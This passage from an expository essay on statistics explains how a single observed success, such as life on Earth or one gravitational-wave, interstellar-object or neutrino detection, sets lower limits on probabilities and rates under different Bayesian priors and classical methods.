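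A density with this shape is called the Haldane prior, after the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, and is proportional to 1/[p(1 − p)]. Kipping and Lewis also derive it from a model of places that become occupied and then empty again. If r is the rate at which occupants appear divided by the rate at which they die out, the long-run fraction of occupied places is r/(1 + r). Because nobody knows r even roughly, they give equal weight to each tenfold range of r, and the occupied fraction then follows the Haldane prior. They see no clear justification for preferring the density from Jeffreys' rule.

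At the lower end the Haldane prior behaves like the log-uniform one, so a single success removes the need for a cutoff there. But the prior also has infinite weight near p = 1, and a success doesn't remove it, because "at least one of N" is certain when p = 1. The prior therefore needs an upper cutoff, and the lower limit depends on it. If p can go up to 1 − 10⁻¹⁵, the limit for ten thousand planets is 5.1 × 10⁻⁴. If p can go up to 1 − 10⁻³⁰, the limit is 2.9 × 10⁻³, and it keeps rising as the upper cutoff approaches 1. The power-law rule covers only the lower end, so a prior that also peaks near p = 1 needs a separate check there.

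### Lacki's log log prior

Disagreements about p are often disagreements about how many conditions have to be met. Lacki (2016), in *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences*, uses this idea to build a prior for the probability that intelligence evolves at a suitable site, and notes that the same reasoning could apply to the origin of life. If n independent conditions must hold, each with probability 1/2, then p = 2^(−n). One condition gives p = 1/2, ten give about 1/1000, and a hundred give about 10⁻³⁰. An optimist who counts a few conditions and a pessimist who counts thousands would therefore differ by hundreds of powers of ten. If we do not know even the order of magnitude of n, then n should have a log-uniform prior. Since n is proportional to −ln p, the prior on p is flat in ln(−ln p). Lacki uses ln(1 − ln p), where the added 1 keeps the expression finite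 at p = 1.

This prior can span an enormous range of p and still give appreciable weight to ordinary probabilities. Lacki bases the cutoff on the number of possible states of some system, arguing that p can hardly be smaller than the chance of hitting one particular state at random. His widest range uses all the states of the observable universe, about e^(3 × 10¹²²), and his preferred one uses the possible sequences of a genome. The genome cutoff gives an 18% probability that intelligence exists elsewhere in the observable universe. Other cutoffs and other assumptions about the number of sites give between 1.4% and 47%.

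The prior density in p is proportional to 1/[p(1 − ln p)]. Near zero this is slightly less steep than 1/p, so it passes the test, and after one success the cutoff no longer matters. For ten thousand planets the lower limit is about 1.9 × 10⁻⁴, about three times the log-uniform figure, whether one counts the states of a genome or of the universe.

Lacki does not make this update. He assumes that the universe is so large that intelligence was bound to appear somewhere, which amounts to using the constant likelihood. His lower limit is therefore the same as the prior's, which is 10^(−580 million) with the genome cutoff. Whether we count our existence as evidence affects the limit far more here than the choice between his prior and the log-uniform one.

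### An estimate from chemistry

A theory of how life begins would replace all these arguments, and some partial attempts exist. Totani (2019), in *Emergence of life in an inflationary universe*, calculates how often chance alone would assemble a strand of RNA that can copy itself. RNA is a chain of four kinds of unit, called nucleotides, and many biologists think it served as both genes and enzymes in the earliest life. RNA strands shorter than about 25 nucleotides have no known function. Totani considers 40 to 60 the shortest length at which one can reasonably hope for self-copying, and laboratory strands that copy RNA have more than 100.

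The calculation assumes that nucleotides attach to a growing strand one at a time and at random, for instance on the surface of clay. Each strand gains about one nucleotide per cycle of wetting and drying, so the fraction that reaches length 40 is about 1/40!, or 10⁻⁴⁸. The chance that such a strand has one particular sequence is 1/4⁴⁰, or 10⁻²⁴. Totani assumes that a young planet has 10²⁵ nucleotides and one cycle a year for half a billion years, which makes 5 × 10³³ attempts. Multiplying the three numbers gives an expected 5 × 10⁻³⁹ strands with that sequence per planet. If one star in ten has a habitable planet, life originates about once per 10³⁹ stars, which is about 10¹⁷ times the number of stars in the observable universe.

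The result depends steeply on the strand's length. A strand of 21 nucleotides would form about once per star, one of 32 once per observable universe, and one of 97 once in 10¹⁷⁸ stars. Totani argues from this, as in the beaker argument, that life would arise on a moderate fraction of planets only if the required length fell in a very narrow range, so either nearly all planets or almost none should have it.

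The mechanism is less certain than the arithmetic. Under the original assumptions, it would take roughly 10⁴⁴ stars to form one strand of 42 nucleotides. If a fifth of the strands survive each cycle and keep growing for five cycles, such a strand forms about once in the observable universe, which lowers the number of stars needed by more than twenty powers of ten. Totani also acknowledges that faster chemical routes may exist, in which case abiogenesis could be common.

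To use such an estimate as a prior, one has to add an uncertainty. If the prior on the logarithm of p is a bell curve centred on p = 10⁻³⁸, it falls off faster than any power of p, so it needs no cutoff. Multiplying it by p moves the centre up by 2.3 times the square of its width, measured in powers of ten. If the width is one power of ten, the centre moves to 10⁻³⁵·⁷ and the lower limit on p is 5 × 10⁻³⁸. If the width is three, the centre moves to 10⁻¹⁷ and the limit is 6 × 10⁻²³.

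So a *less* certain chemist ends up with a much higher floor, because the observation picks out the upper tail of the prior and a wider curve has more of it. The lower limit is then mostly a statement about how wrong the chemist thinks the estimate could be, and the spread in the published assumptions is far more than three powers of ten. (All this applies if N covers only our Galaxy. Totani counts planets in the whole universe that cosmic inflation created, probably more than 10¹⁰⁰ stars, so that a tiny p and a living Earth are no surprise together.)

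### Is the log-uniform prior uninformative?

Balbi and Lingam note that statisticians usually call the log-uniform prior "uninformative". There is a good argument for this when the unknown has units, as a waiting time T does. Brewer points out that a density proportional to 1/T is the only one that stays the same whether T is measured in billions or trillions of years. The prior is also the same whether one asks about p or 1/p, since equal weight for every power of ten of p is equal weight for every power of ten of 1/p. It also lets the data change the lower limit more. In the table of published limits, one success among ten thousand planets raises the agnostic's lower limit by a factor of 10^10, far more than the optimist's or the pessimist's.

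A probability has no units, though, and it cannot exceed 1. Giving equal weight to every power of ten also requires choosing which quantity to apply this to. Applying it to the odds p/(1 − p) instead of p gives the Haldane prior, with a lower limit at least nine times higher in the examples above. Angerhausen and colleagues, who use priors of this kind for surveys of exoplanets, call the density from Jeffreys' rule neutral. They describe the Haldane prior as favouring values near zero, although it is close to a prior that another group calls agnostic.

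The prior also builds in a strong assumption about whether life should exist at all, and this assumption depends on the cutoff. With a cutoff of 10⁻¹⁵, the prior probability that at least one of ten thousand planets has life is 28%. With a cutoff of 10⁻³⁰, it is 14%. Lowering the cutoff further can make life elsewhere arbitrarily improbable. Lacki describes an argument by the physicist Max Tegmark that relies on this. If the probability of intelligence could as easily be 10⁻¹⁰⁰ as 10⁻¹⁰, then little of the prior weight is left for values above 10⁻²¹, and we are probably alone in the observable universe.

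This does no harm to the lower limit from our own existence, because nobody doubts that there is life on Earth and dividing by the total weight removes the prior probability of the observation. It does harm when the event itself is in doubt, as it could be for a future detection. If a report of a success has some chance ε of being an error, the likelihood levels off at ε as p goes to zero. Without the factor of p that removed the cutoff, the infinite weight near zero returns. Lacki worked through an extreme case, a survey of ten billion planets that reports one with intelligent life, with a cutoff at one over ten to the power 10¹⁰⁰. Under the log-uniform prior, a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of a glitch is enough to leave most of the posterior on far smaller values of p. Under the log log prior, the report outweighs the prior as long as the chance of a glitch is below about one in ten thousand.

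Kipping prefers the word "diffuse" to "uninformative" because he thinks every prior informs the posterior to some degree. He shows this with surveys of 25 planets in which a positive result can come either from life or from something that imitates it. When he drew 100,000 simulated surveys from uniform priors on both rates, only 136 had no positive results. Someone who adopted these priors out of ignorance would therefore be nearly certain, before observing any planets, of getting at least one positive result.

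The log-uniform prior can also fairly be called "diffuse". It still makes a definite assumption, that we don't know the order of magnitude of p, and a chemist with a theory could reasonably reject it. Its practical advantage for this problem is that the agnostic's limit comes mainly from N, which astronomers may one day be able to measure, whereas the optimist's limit comes from the prior and the pessimist's from the cutoff.

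## One event when every trial has been counted

A physicist who searches for a rare process usually knows how large the search was. If the search found exactly one event, the failed trials are evidence against large values of p, which the at-least-one likelihood cannot rule out.

The exactly-one likelihood, Np(1 − p)^(N−1), becomes simpler when N is large and p is small:

L = μe^(−μ)

Only the product μ = Np is left, which is convenient because it is often unclear what a single trial would be. A gravitational-wave detector, for example, is sensitive to mergers of black holes or neutron stars within some volume of space while it runs. We could divide that volume and time into a million trials or a billion, and μ would be the same. Physicists therefore quote the exposure of the search instead of N. Here the exposure is volume multiplied by time. The rate R, the number of events per unit of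 volume and time, replaces p, so μ = R × exposure.

### Three priors and their limits

With a uniform prior on μ, the posterior density is the likelihood itself, μe^(−μ), whose total weight is already 1. The weight below a value m is

1 − (1 + m)e^(−m)

With a uniform prior, the posterior probability that μ is below m is 1 − (1 + m)e^(−m), which equals 0.05 at m = 0.36 and 0.95 at m = 4.74. A prior proportional to 1/μ cancels the μ in the likelihood and leaves e^(−μ). The probability below m is then 1 − e^(−m), and the corresponding limits are 0.051 and 3.00. Jeffreys' rule for the mean of a Poisson count gives a prior between these two, 1/√μ. Its posterior, proportional to √μ e^(−μ), has no comparably simple integral, but Maxwell shows that the limits for all three priors can be read from tables of the chi-square distribution. After one event, each limit is half the tabulated value, with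 four degrees of freedom for the uniform prior, three for 1/√μ and two for 1/μ.

| Prior on μ | Posterior density | 5% point | Median | 95% point | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | μe^(−μ) | 0.36 | 1.68 | 4.74 | 2 |
| 1/√μ | ∝ √μ e^(−μ) | 0.18 | 1.18 | 3.91 | 1.5 |
| 1/μ | e^(−μ) | 0.051 | 0.69 | 3.00 | 1 |
| Classical limits | none | 0.051 | | 4.74 | |

The lower limit, which is the 5% point, changes by a factor of seven between the uniform prior and the 1/μ prior, whereas in Balbi and Lingam's table for ten thousand planets the choice of prior changed the limit on p by a factor of 10^13. Comparing the lower limits on p for the two descriptions, again with ten thousand trials, shows where the difference comes from.

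| Prior on p | At least one success | Exactly one success |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.05 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Log-uniform | 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Inverse-square, cutoff 10⁻¹⁵ | 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The 9,999 failures lower the optimist's limit by a factor of about 1,400, because they rule out the large values that the uniform prior favored. They do not help the pessimist, whose limit still follows the cutoff, because the two likelihoods are the same near zero. Even an exponent of 1.5 lowers the limit on μ to 0.002. The factor of seven therefore holds for the three priors that physicists commonly use, but would not reassure someone with a good reason to expect tiny values.

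### Where the classical limits come from

The classical lower limit is the value of μ at which the probability of one or more events, 1 − e^(−μ), is 5%. With a 1/μ prior, the posterior probability below μ is also 1 − e^(−μ), so both lower limits are 0.051.

The frequentist upper limit excludes values of μ that would produce one event or fewer less than 5% of the time. That probability is e^(−μ) + μe^(−μ) = (1 + μ)e^(−μ), which is also the posterior probability above μ under a uniform prior, so the frequentist and Bayesian upper limits are both 4.74. In the lectures *Statistics for Particle Physics*, Cowan (2026) calls this agreement between the upper limits a "coincidence", in quotation marks. The upper limits agree for any number of observed events, as long as there is no background.

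No single prior reproduces both ends of the classical interval, because "one or more" and "one or fewer" both include the result that occurred. The classical interval counts that result twice, which makes it wider than any of the three Bayesian ones but preserves its guarantee of at least 95% coverage. Maxwell calculated how often each kind of 95% interval contains the true value of μ, for values from 0.1 to 75. The classical interval never fell below 95%. The Bayesian intervals averaged about 95% but fell well below that at some small values of μ.

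Porter (2025), in *Confidence intervals for the Poisson distribution*, recommends the classical interval for a different reason. He separates describing a result from inferring the true value. In his view, an interval from 0.051 to 4.74 only restates that the search found one event, in the units of the quantity people care about. Deciding what to believe about μ requires a prior, and Porter sees no guarantee that two people will agree on one. So he would have the experimenter publish the description and let readers draw their own conclusions. This seems sensible for a published table, but it does not settle what lower limit on μ a reader should believe.

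### Stopping at the first success

Suppose that a search ended after n trials with a single success, which came on the last trial. If the plan was to stop at the first success, the likelihood is

p(1 − p)^(n−1)

Planning to run n trials whatever happened only multiplies this likelihood by n, which leaves the posterior unchanged, as with the forty balls drawn from the urn. Similarly, for a detector that runs for a time T, the likelihood is proportional to Re^(−RT) whether the physicists fixed T in advance or switched the detector off when the event arrived.

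Classical limits do depend on the plan, since they account for results that could have occurred but did not. Under the stopping plan, a large p would have ended the search earlier. The upper limit is the value of p at which the chance of no success in the first n − 1 trials, (1 − p)^(n−1), falls to 5%. That gives μ = 3.00 instead of 4.74. The lower limit remains 0.051, so the classical interval now matches the one from the 1/μ prior.

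Nuclear physicists use this version of the problem when they measure how long a newly made atom survives. *Bayesian Analysis of the Uncertainty in Decay Lifetimes* (Hourdillé, Lallouet and Boilley, 2021) studies superheavy elements, for which a laboratory may produce only a few atoms. With a prior proportional to 1/τ, where τ is the average lifetime, the Bayesian and classical intervals are identical if both leave equal probability in each tail. A waiting time varies continuously, so the observed value has zero probability and adds nothing when both tails include it.

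One decay after a time t puts τ between 0.33t and 19.5t with 90% probability. The posterior mean of τ is infinite, because the formula for n decays contains the factor n/(n − 1). Three atoms of nihonium-278 decayed after 0.344, 0.667 and 4.93 milliseconds. The first decay alone would give a 90% interval of 0.11 to 6.7 milliseconds, and the last alone would give 1.6 to 96 milliseconds. These intervals overlap, and all three decays together give 1.28 to 4.34 milliseconds at the lower confidence level of 68%.

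The stopping plan can affect a Bayesian calculation only through the prior. Jeffreys' rule derives the prior from the experiment. *Objectively derived default "prior" depends on stopping rule* (Kahrimanis 2002) applies the rule to a rate r under two stopping plans. The prior is 1/√r if the duration is fixed and 1/r if the experiment runs until it has recorded a set number of events. Two teams that followed these plans and saw the same single event after the same running time would then publish lower limits on μ of 0.18 and 0.051 respectively.

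Kahrimanis accepts this as a drawback of using a prior that expresses no belief, and agrees that the stopping rule is irrelevant to anyone who has a dependable prior. He also points out that the plan can be hard to establish, for example when an experiment ended because of a quarrel or lack of money. The value of a physical constant surely doesn't depend on anyone's plans, so it seems better to choose one prior for it and keep it.

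### Why the first published rate is often too high

Even when every trial has been counted, published rates tend to be too high, because teams that find nothing publish an upper limit and teams that find one event publish a rate. Suppose that the true μ is 0.1 for each of many similar searches. About nine in ten find nothing. Nearly all the others find one event and estimate that μ = 1, which is ten times too high. If μ is 0.01, a search that finds one event overestimates it a hundredfold.

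The estimate "events divided by exposure" is right on average over all the searches. Over the successful ones alone, it is too high on average by the factor

1/(1 − e^(−μ))

This is about 10.5 for μ = 0.1, 1.6 for μ = 1 and 1.05 for μ = 3. The excess is a problem only in the first kind of case, where success was unlikely, but one cannot tell from a single event whether that was so.

Intervals can also fall short of their stated coverage. In Maxwell's calculation, the 95% interval from the uniform prior contained the true value only 81.9% of the time in the worst case. This figure is e^(−0.2), the probability of finding no events when the true μ is 0.2. The 95% interval with equal tails begins at 0.24 after one event, so the 18.1% of searches that find any events all publish intervals that lie entirely above the true value. For the 1/√μ prior, the worst case was 90.5%, at a true value of 0.1,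 for the same reason.

A Bayesian whose prior matched the actual spread of μ across all such searches would not have this problem, because that prior would already allow for the many searches with little chance of success. The default priors are conventions and do not describe any such population. The uniform prior, for example, makes a μ between 9 and 10 ten times as probable as a μ between 0 and 0.1.

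Stopping at the first event also inflates the simple estimate of the rate, which is one divided by the exposure, but it doesn't change the likelihood. This estimate is above the true rate 63% of the time and more than ten times too high nearly 10% of the time. Leaving out other people's searches that found nothing has a similar effect and is harder for a reader to notice.

### Black holes: GW150914

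In September 2015 the two LIGO detectors recorded GW150914, the first gravitational-wave signal ever detected. It came from the merger of two black holes with about 36 and 29 times the mass of the Sun. In *The Rate of Binary Black Hole Mergers Inferred from Advanced LIGO Observations*, Abbott (2016) reports what the LIGO and Virgo collaborations inferred from it about the rate of such mergers.

The detectors ran with unchanged settings for 39 days around the signal, and both were observing for a total of 16 days. The physicists set the search threshold so that noise would cross it about once a century, and GW150914 was the only signal above it. To measure the exposure, they added simulated signals to the data and counted how many the search recovered, which gave 0.082 cubic gigaparsecs times years. (A gigaparsec is about 3.3 billion light-years.) With the 1/√μ prior, they found a median rate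 of 14 per cubic gigaparsec per year, with a 90% interval from 2 to 53.

The table of limits nearly reproduces this. Dividing 0.18, 1.18 and 3.91 by 0.082 gives 2.1, 14 and 48. The published upper end is somewhat higher because the exposure was uncertain, by roughly 40% downward and 65% upward. The median would have been 8 with the 1/μ prior and 20 with the uniform prior.

Abbott (2016) notes in *Supplement*, the technical companion to the rate paper, that the posterior mean for N events is N, N + 1/2 or N + 1 under the three priors, and that the choice made little difference to the main results. Those results used a much lower threshold and a statistical model that allowed for a mixture of noise and real signals. The model suggested roughly three to five real signals in the data, including a second candidate that two searches rated 84% and 91% likely to be real, and a difference of one half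 matters less with that many events than with one.

The assumption about mass mattered more than the prior. Heavy black holes produce stronger signals, so the detectors cover a larger volume for them. The estimate of 14 assumes that every pair resembles the one that produced GW150914. When the physicists instead gave equal weight to each power of ten in mass and used all the candidates, the median was 61. A distribution with many more light black holes gave 200. Before publication, the collaborations corrected an exposure error that had made these last two rates too low by a factor of about two. The overall range was 2 to 600, and earlier predictions had run from 0.1 to 300.

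As of September 2026, the latest catalogue was *GWTC-5.0* (2026), by the LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA collaborations (Tiwari 2026, *The Chirp-Mass Ladder*). *GWTC-5.0* analyses 267 mergers and estimates that pairs of black holes merge at a rate of 27.5 to 49.4 per cubic gigaparsec per year at a redshift of 0.2. This range lies inside the interval from the single event.

The agreement is partly luck, because the new figure covers black holes of all masses and the old one covered only pairs like GW150914. In the new analysis, 60% to 72% of mergers have a heavier member of 8 to 15 solar masses. That leaves roughly 10 to 15 mergers per cubic gigaparsec per year for all other masses combined, and pairs like GW150914 can be only some of these. So the median of 14 was probably modestly too high for the class it described, and the lower end of the interval was a good guide.

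### Neutron stars: GW170817

The first LIGO observing run, with 49 days of joint data, found no mergers of neutron stars, which gave a 90% upper limit on their rate of 12,600 per cubic gigaparsec per year. The second run, with 117 days of joint data, produced one very strong signal from a pair of neutron stars, GW170817, on 17 August 2017, near the end of the run. Abbott (2017), in *GW170817*, estimated the rate at 1540 in the same units, with a 90% interval from 320 to 4740. The calculation used the first run's result as its prior and assumed that neutron star masses are spread evenly between one and two solar masses.

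The current catalogue gives an interval of 5.1 to 154.7, which is entirely below the 2017 interval. The catalogue's two models have medians of 23 and 59, and the original estimate is 26 to 66 times higher than these. The detectors have become far more sensitive since 2017, but they have found only one other clear merger of two neutron stars, GW190425, in 2019. The latest part of the data contains no new source with a neutron star.

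The 2017 interval can be used to estimate how lucky the detection was. A uniform prior and one event roughly reproduce its median and lower end if the exposure is about 0.0011 Gpc³ yr. At the current median rates, the expected number of detections in that exposure is 0.025 to 0.065, so one such search in 15 to 40 would have found a signal. Even at the top of the current range, the chance would have been about one in six.

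The analysis was sound. A 90% interval should miss about one time in ten, and more often on the high side among first detections, as the previous calculation showed. The first run found no events, but this lowered the estimate only a little because that run had much less exposure than the second.

### 'Oumuamua

Astronomers using the Pan-STARRS telescope in Hawaii discovered 'Oumuamua in October 2017. This small body, with no visible cloud of gas or dust, was the first known object from outside the Solar System to pass through it. Do, Tucker and Tonry (2018), in *Interstellar Interlopers*, modelled which such objects the telescope could have detected in about three and a half years of observing, given their speed, direction and size. They inferred a density of about 0.2 per cubic astronomical unit (one astronomical unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun), or one object in an effective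 search volume of five cubic units. They concluded that every star would have to contribute debris to sustain this surprisingly high density.

For one event, the 90% interval is 0.07 to 0.95 under the uniform prior, 0.035 to 0.78 under 1/√μ and 0.01 to 0.6 under 1/μ. These intervals span from one to nearly two powers of ten, so a requirement placed on every star looks much less firm when calculated from the lower end.

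Two more interstellar objects followed, 2I/Borisov in August 2019 and 3I/ATLAS in July 2025. They should not be counted with 'Oumuamua as three successes, because they came from different searches. An amateur astronomer found Borisov with his own telescope, and a survey designed to warn of asteroid impacts found 3I/ATLAS. Both are also active comets, whose clouds of gas and dust make them visible across a far larger volume than a bare rock of 'Oumuamua's size, so one detection implies a far lower density. Combining the three would mean dividing by a single exposure that is wrong for each of them.

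For small inactive objects like 'Oumuamua, the count was still one when 3I/ATLAS appeared. If Pan-STARRS had continued at its earlier pace for the seven and three-quarter years between the two, it should have found about 2.2 more at a density of 0.2, with an 11% chance of finding none. Pooling the whole period gives an effective volume of about 16 cubic units, a simple estimate of 0.06, and an interval from 0.011 to 0.24 under the 1/√μ prior. The calculation is rough because the telescope and its software changed over the period. Still, the estimate falls, as estimates from a first event usually do, and the original figure of 0.2 is inside the new interval.

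### A neutrino that two larger detectors did not see

On 13 February 2023 a muon with an energy of about 120 PeV (1 PeV is 10¹⁵ electronvolts) crossed ARCA, a detector that the KM3NeT collaboration is building on the sea floor off Sicily. *Observation of an ultra-high-energy cosmic neutrino with KM3NeT* (2025) describes the event, KM3-230213A. The muon's path was nearly horizontal, and a muon from the atmosphere could not have crossed the rock and water along that path. The detected muon most probably came from a neutrino of still higher energy that struck matter near the detector. No one had recorded a neutrino with so much energy before.

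ARCA had been running in its configuration at the time for 335 days. The collaboration calculated the neutrino flux that would produce one such event in that exposure, assuming that the neutrinos arrive equally from all directions and that their flux falls as the inverse square of their energy. The flux multiplied by the energy squared was 5.8 × 10⁻⁸ GeV per square centimetre per second per steradian, with a 68% interval from 2.1 to 15.9 × 10⁻⁸. The calculation used no prior, and the interval corresponds to a μ between 0.37 and 2.75, a standard classical result for one event without background.

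This is correct for one detector, but two others had been sensitive to the same neutrinos for much longer. IceCube, in the ice at the South Pole, and the Pierre Auger Observatory in Argentina had found nothing in this energy range. If the flux were 5.8 × 10⁻⁸, they should have seen dozens of events between them.

The collaboration combined all three in a second paper, *The ultra-high-energy event KM3-230213A within the global neutrino landscape* (2025). The best joint estimate was 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, about 77 times lower. At that flux, the expected number of events in ARCA's exposure is 0.013. ARCA recorded the only event with about 1/77 of the total exposure.

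The two estimates disagree under any of the three priors. With 1/μ, for example, ARCA alone gives a 90% interval from 3.0 × 10⁻⁹ to 1.7 × 10⁻⁷. Dividing the same limits among all three detectors gives 3.8 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2.2 × 10⁻⁹, and the two intervals do not overlap. The collaboration puts the tension between KM3NeT and the other data at 2.5 to 3 standard deviations, which is a concern but not enough to show that anything is wrong.

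Whether the lower figure is right depends on what produced the neutrino. The joint estimate assumes a steady flux from the whole sky, so every year of empty IceCube data counts. If the neutrino came from a brief outburst in one place, the relevant exposure is each detector's exposure to that patch of sky at that moment, and empty data from other times and parts of the sky are weak evidence about the outburst. One event is not enough to distinguish these cases, so a physicist has to decide which searches to count before setting a lower limit.

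## An unknown number of trials and the expected number of successes

Each detector in the neutrino search had a known size and running time, but the number of trials for abiogenesis is uncertain by many powers of ten. This is partly because astronomers disagree about which planets are suitable and partly because one could count things other than planets.

### Molecules, ponds, planets

*The cosmological model of eternal inflation* (Koonin, 2007) assumes that a tenth of the 10²² stars in the observable universe have a habitable planet the size of Earth, that RNA forms in 1% of a layer ten kilometres thick on each planet, and that every cubic centimetre of this volume makes one strand per second. Ten billion years would then produce about 1.6 × 10⁶¹ strands. If each had 100 nucleotides in random order, any particular sequence would turn up about ten times. Koonin describes several of these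 inputs as gross overestimates, since the aim is an upper bound on what chance could do. Totani, counting over the same volume, expects a particular sequence of only 32 nucleotides to appear once. The answers differ so much mainly because Koonin's trials begin with finished strands and Totani's with loose nucleotides.

A trial can also be a small volume of suitable material over a short time. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, write the probability that life arises on a planet as 1 − e^(−λVt), where V is the volume of material, t is the time available and λ is the rate of origins per unit of volume and time. The product Vt takes the place of N. They estimate that t is uncertain by about three powers of ten and V by 20 or more, because life may need a thin warm film instead of a whole ocean. They allow at least 200 powers of ten of uncertainty for λVt as a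 whole.

*Origin of Life on Mars* sorts the possible settings for an origin of life into ponds at ordinary temperatures, geothermal hot springs, vents on the ocean floor and a fourth class for anything else. The expected number of origins in each class is the number of settings times the probability per setting, and the total is the sum over the four classes.

In *A Bayesian Analysis of the Probability of the Origin of Life*, Lingam, Nichols and Balbi (2024) count each site on Earth where life could have started as one trial, assuming that life did start here and did not arrive from space. Possible sites include hydrothermal vents, lakes, impact sites and natural nuclear reactors like one that formed in Gabon two billion years ago, according to Universe Today's *Asking the big question where did life originate*. Nobody knows how many such sites the young Earth had, so Lingam and colleagues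 try 10, 10¹⁶ and 10³¹.

For the agnostic prior, the inferred probability of life per site is almost inversely proportional to the number of sites. Lingam had expected more sites to make life more likely, as more lottery tickets improve the chance of a prize, according to Florida Tech, his university. But if we know only that somebody in an office won a prize, then the more tickets the office held, the lower each ticket's chance of winning could have been. With a log-uniform prior and a cutoff low enough not to matter, the lower limits on the probability per site are 0.015, 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ and 2 × 10⁻³⁰ for the three numbers of sites.

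The at-least-one likelihood allows any number of origins of life on Earth, including some whose descendants died out. A reader's comment under the Universe Today article wrongly objects that it assumes life began only once.

A better objection is that the limits imply a great deal about other planets from the evidence of one. Multiplying each limit by its number of sites gives an expected number of origins on Earth of at least 0.15, 3.6 or 20. With 10¹⁶ sites, life would arise on at least 97% of planets like ours. This happens because the calculation counts only Earth's sites. It uses the at-least-one likelihood for the sites but the picked-trial likelihood for the planets, as if someone had chosen Earth before knowing that it had life.

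Suppose instead that three billion planets in the Galaxy have 10¹⁶ sites each, and that we count them all. The lower limit per site falls by a factor of a billion, to 3.6 × 10⁻²⁵, and the expected number of origins per planet need only exceed 3.6 × 10⁻⁹. Dividing Earth into 10³¹ sites rather than ten changed the limit on the expected number by a factor of 140, whereas leaving out the other planets changes it by a factor of a billion. The size of a trial therefore matters less than how large a region we count, and the same question arises for the Galaxy and for the observable universe.

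### Only the product enters the likelihood

The expected number μ is 1 both in a galaxy with ten thousand suitable planets and p = 10⁻⁴ and in a galaxy with a billion suitable planets and p = 10⁻⁹. The probability of life on at least one planet is 0.6321 in both, with the first difference in the fifth decimal place. Someone who knows only that the galaxy has life somewhere cannot tell which of the two it is.

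When p is small, the likelihood depends on N and p only through their product, so one success cannot bound p unless we know N from another source. For example, the confidence limit on p is 0.051/N.

We can also treat N as a second unknown and give it a prior of its own. Balbi and Lingam cite estimates for the Galaxy that run from a few habitable planets to about as many as there are planets. Suppose that every power of ten from 10 to 10¹⁰ is equally probable for N, and that p has the log-uniform prior. The lower limits are:

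| What we know about N | Lower limit on p | Lower limit on μ |
|---|---|---|
| N = 10 | 0.015 | 0.15 |
| N = 10¹⁰ | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.7 |
| Anywhere between | 9 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.80 |

Between the first two rows, the limit on p changes by a factor of about ninety million and the limit on μ by a factor of eleven. Not knowing N is therefore a severe problem for bounding p but a minor one for bounding μ, provided that the log-uniform prior is acceptable.

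### Why many planets do not imply much life

The argument that billions of planets must produce a lot of life fails if p is far below one divided by the number of planets, and nothing we know about chemistry rules out a p that small.

Sandberg and colleagues use a toy example to show how easily the argument goes wrong. Suppose that intelligent life requires nine steps, and that the probability of each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. The average for each step is 0.1, and multiplying the nine averages gives a chance per star of 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. If that were the true chance, a galaxy of 100 billion stars would be expected to have 100 civilisations, and the chance that it had none would be e^(−100), about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. When they instead drew the nine probabilities at random, 21% of the simulated galaxies were empty, because a few low draws are enough to bring the product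 below one in 100 billion.

Our own existence rules out the very smallest values of p, but the lower confidence limit on the expected number of inhabited planets does not grow with the number of suitable planets. Each additional planet is another opportunity for life, but it also lowers the probability per planet needed to account for us, and the two effects cancel. The limit is 0.051 whether the Galaxy has ten thousand suitable planets or three billion.

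If we learned p from another source, such as laboratory experiments, μ would grow in proportion to N. Balbi and Lingam note that one could then use our existence to set a lower limit on N. If chemists established that p is 10⁻¹², for example, the confidence limit would imply at least 50 billion suitable planets.

### Frank and Sullivan's pessimism line

Astronomers have usually discussed the expected number of civilisations using the Drake equation, which multiplies the rate at which stars form by a series of fractions (stars with planets, planets with life, life that becomes intelligent and so on) and by how long a civilisation remains detectable. Frank and Sullivan (2015), in *A New Empirical Constraint on the Prevalence of Technological Species*, removed this last factor by asking how many technological species have ever arisen, whether or not they survive. That leaves two quantities,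 the number of planets in habitable zones and the probability p that such a planet ever produces a technological species.

They took 2 × 10²² stars for the observable universe and 0.2 habitable-zone planets per star, which makes 4 × 10²¹ planets. They then asked how small p must be for us to be the only such species in cosmic history, and to be on the safe side they set the expected number at 0.01. If one could rerun the history of the universe a hundred times, about one run would then produce a technological species. This gives

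p = 0.01 / (4 × 10²¹) = 2.5 × 10⁻²⁴

Frank and Sullivan call this value the "pessimism line". For our Galaxy alone they count 6 × 10¹⁰ planets, so one expected success corresponds to p = 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹, or one in 60 billion.

They used the line to say how pessimistic one must be to believe that nobody else has ever existed, not as a lower limit on p. A physicist used to counting experiments would notice that it can also be read as a lower limit, because we exist and, at that value of p, 99 of the hundred reruns contain nobody at all.

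### Baak and Snoek's limit of 0.051

Baak and Snoek adopt Whitmire's premise that humanity's existence is evidence, and treat the universe as a counting experiment that has recorded at least one event. The pessimism line then becomes a lower confidence limit on p at the 99% level. At the usual 95% level, 1 − e^(−μ) = 0.05, which gives the familiar lower limit of 0.051 on the expected number of civilisations in the observable universe. They multiply this by the Galaxy's share of the stars, 3 × 10¹¹ out of 2 × 10²², to get a limit of 8 × 10⁻¹³ for the Galaxy.

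The Galactic limit is so low that it excludes hardly any theories. Baak and Snoek note that it rules out only a few of the most extreme versions of the Rare Earth hypothesis. They also point out that when several kinds of planet contribute to μ, the lower limit of 0.051 applies only to the contribution from Earth-like planets. The contribution from icy moons, for example, could still be zero.

They call models that predict μ below 0.051 for the observable universe "statistically excluded". But a confidence limit does not mean that μ exceeds 0.051 with 95% probability. If there are ten million planets, Balbi and Lingam's pessimist, who has an inverse-square prior with a cutoff at 10⁻¹⁵, still gives 82% probability to values of μ below 0.051 after updating on the existence of life. The agnostic, who has a log-uniform prior, gives them 0.3%.

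### Bayesian limits on the expected number

Multiplying Balbi and Lingam's limits on p by N turns them into limits on μ. The last row of the table uses Frank and Sullivan's number of planets in the observable universe.

| Number of planets N | Uniform prior | Log-uniform prior | Inverse-square prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.15 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 10⁴ | 500 | 0.56 | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 10⁷ | 500,000 | 1.06 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
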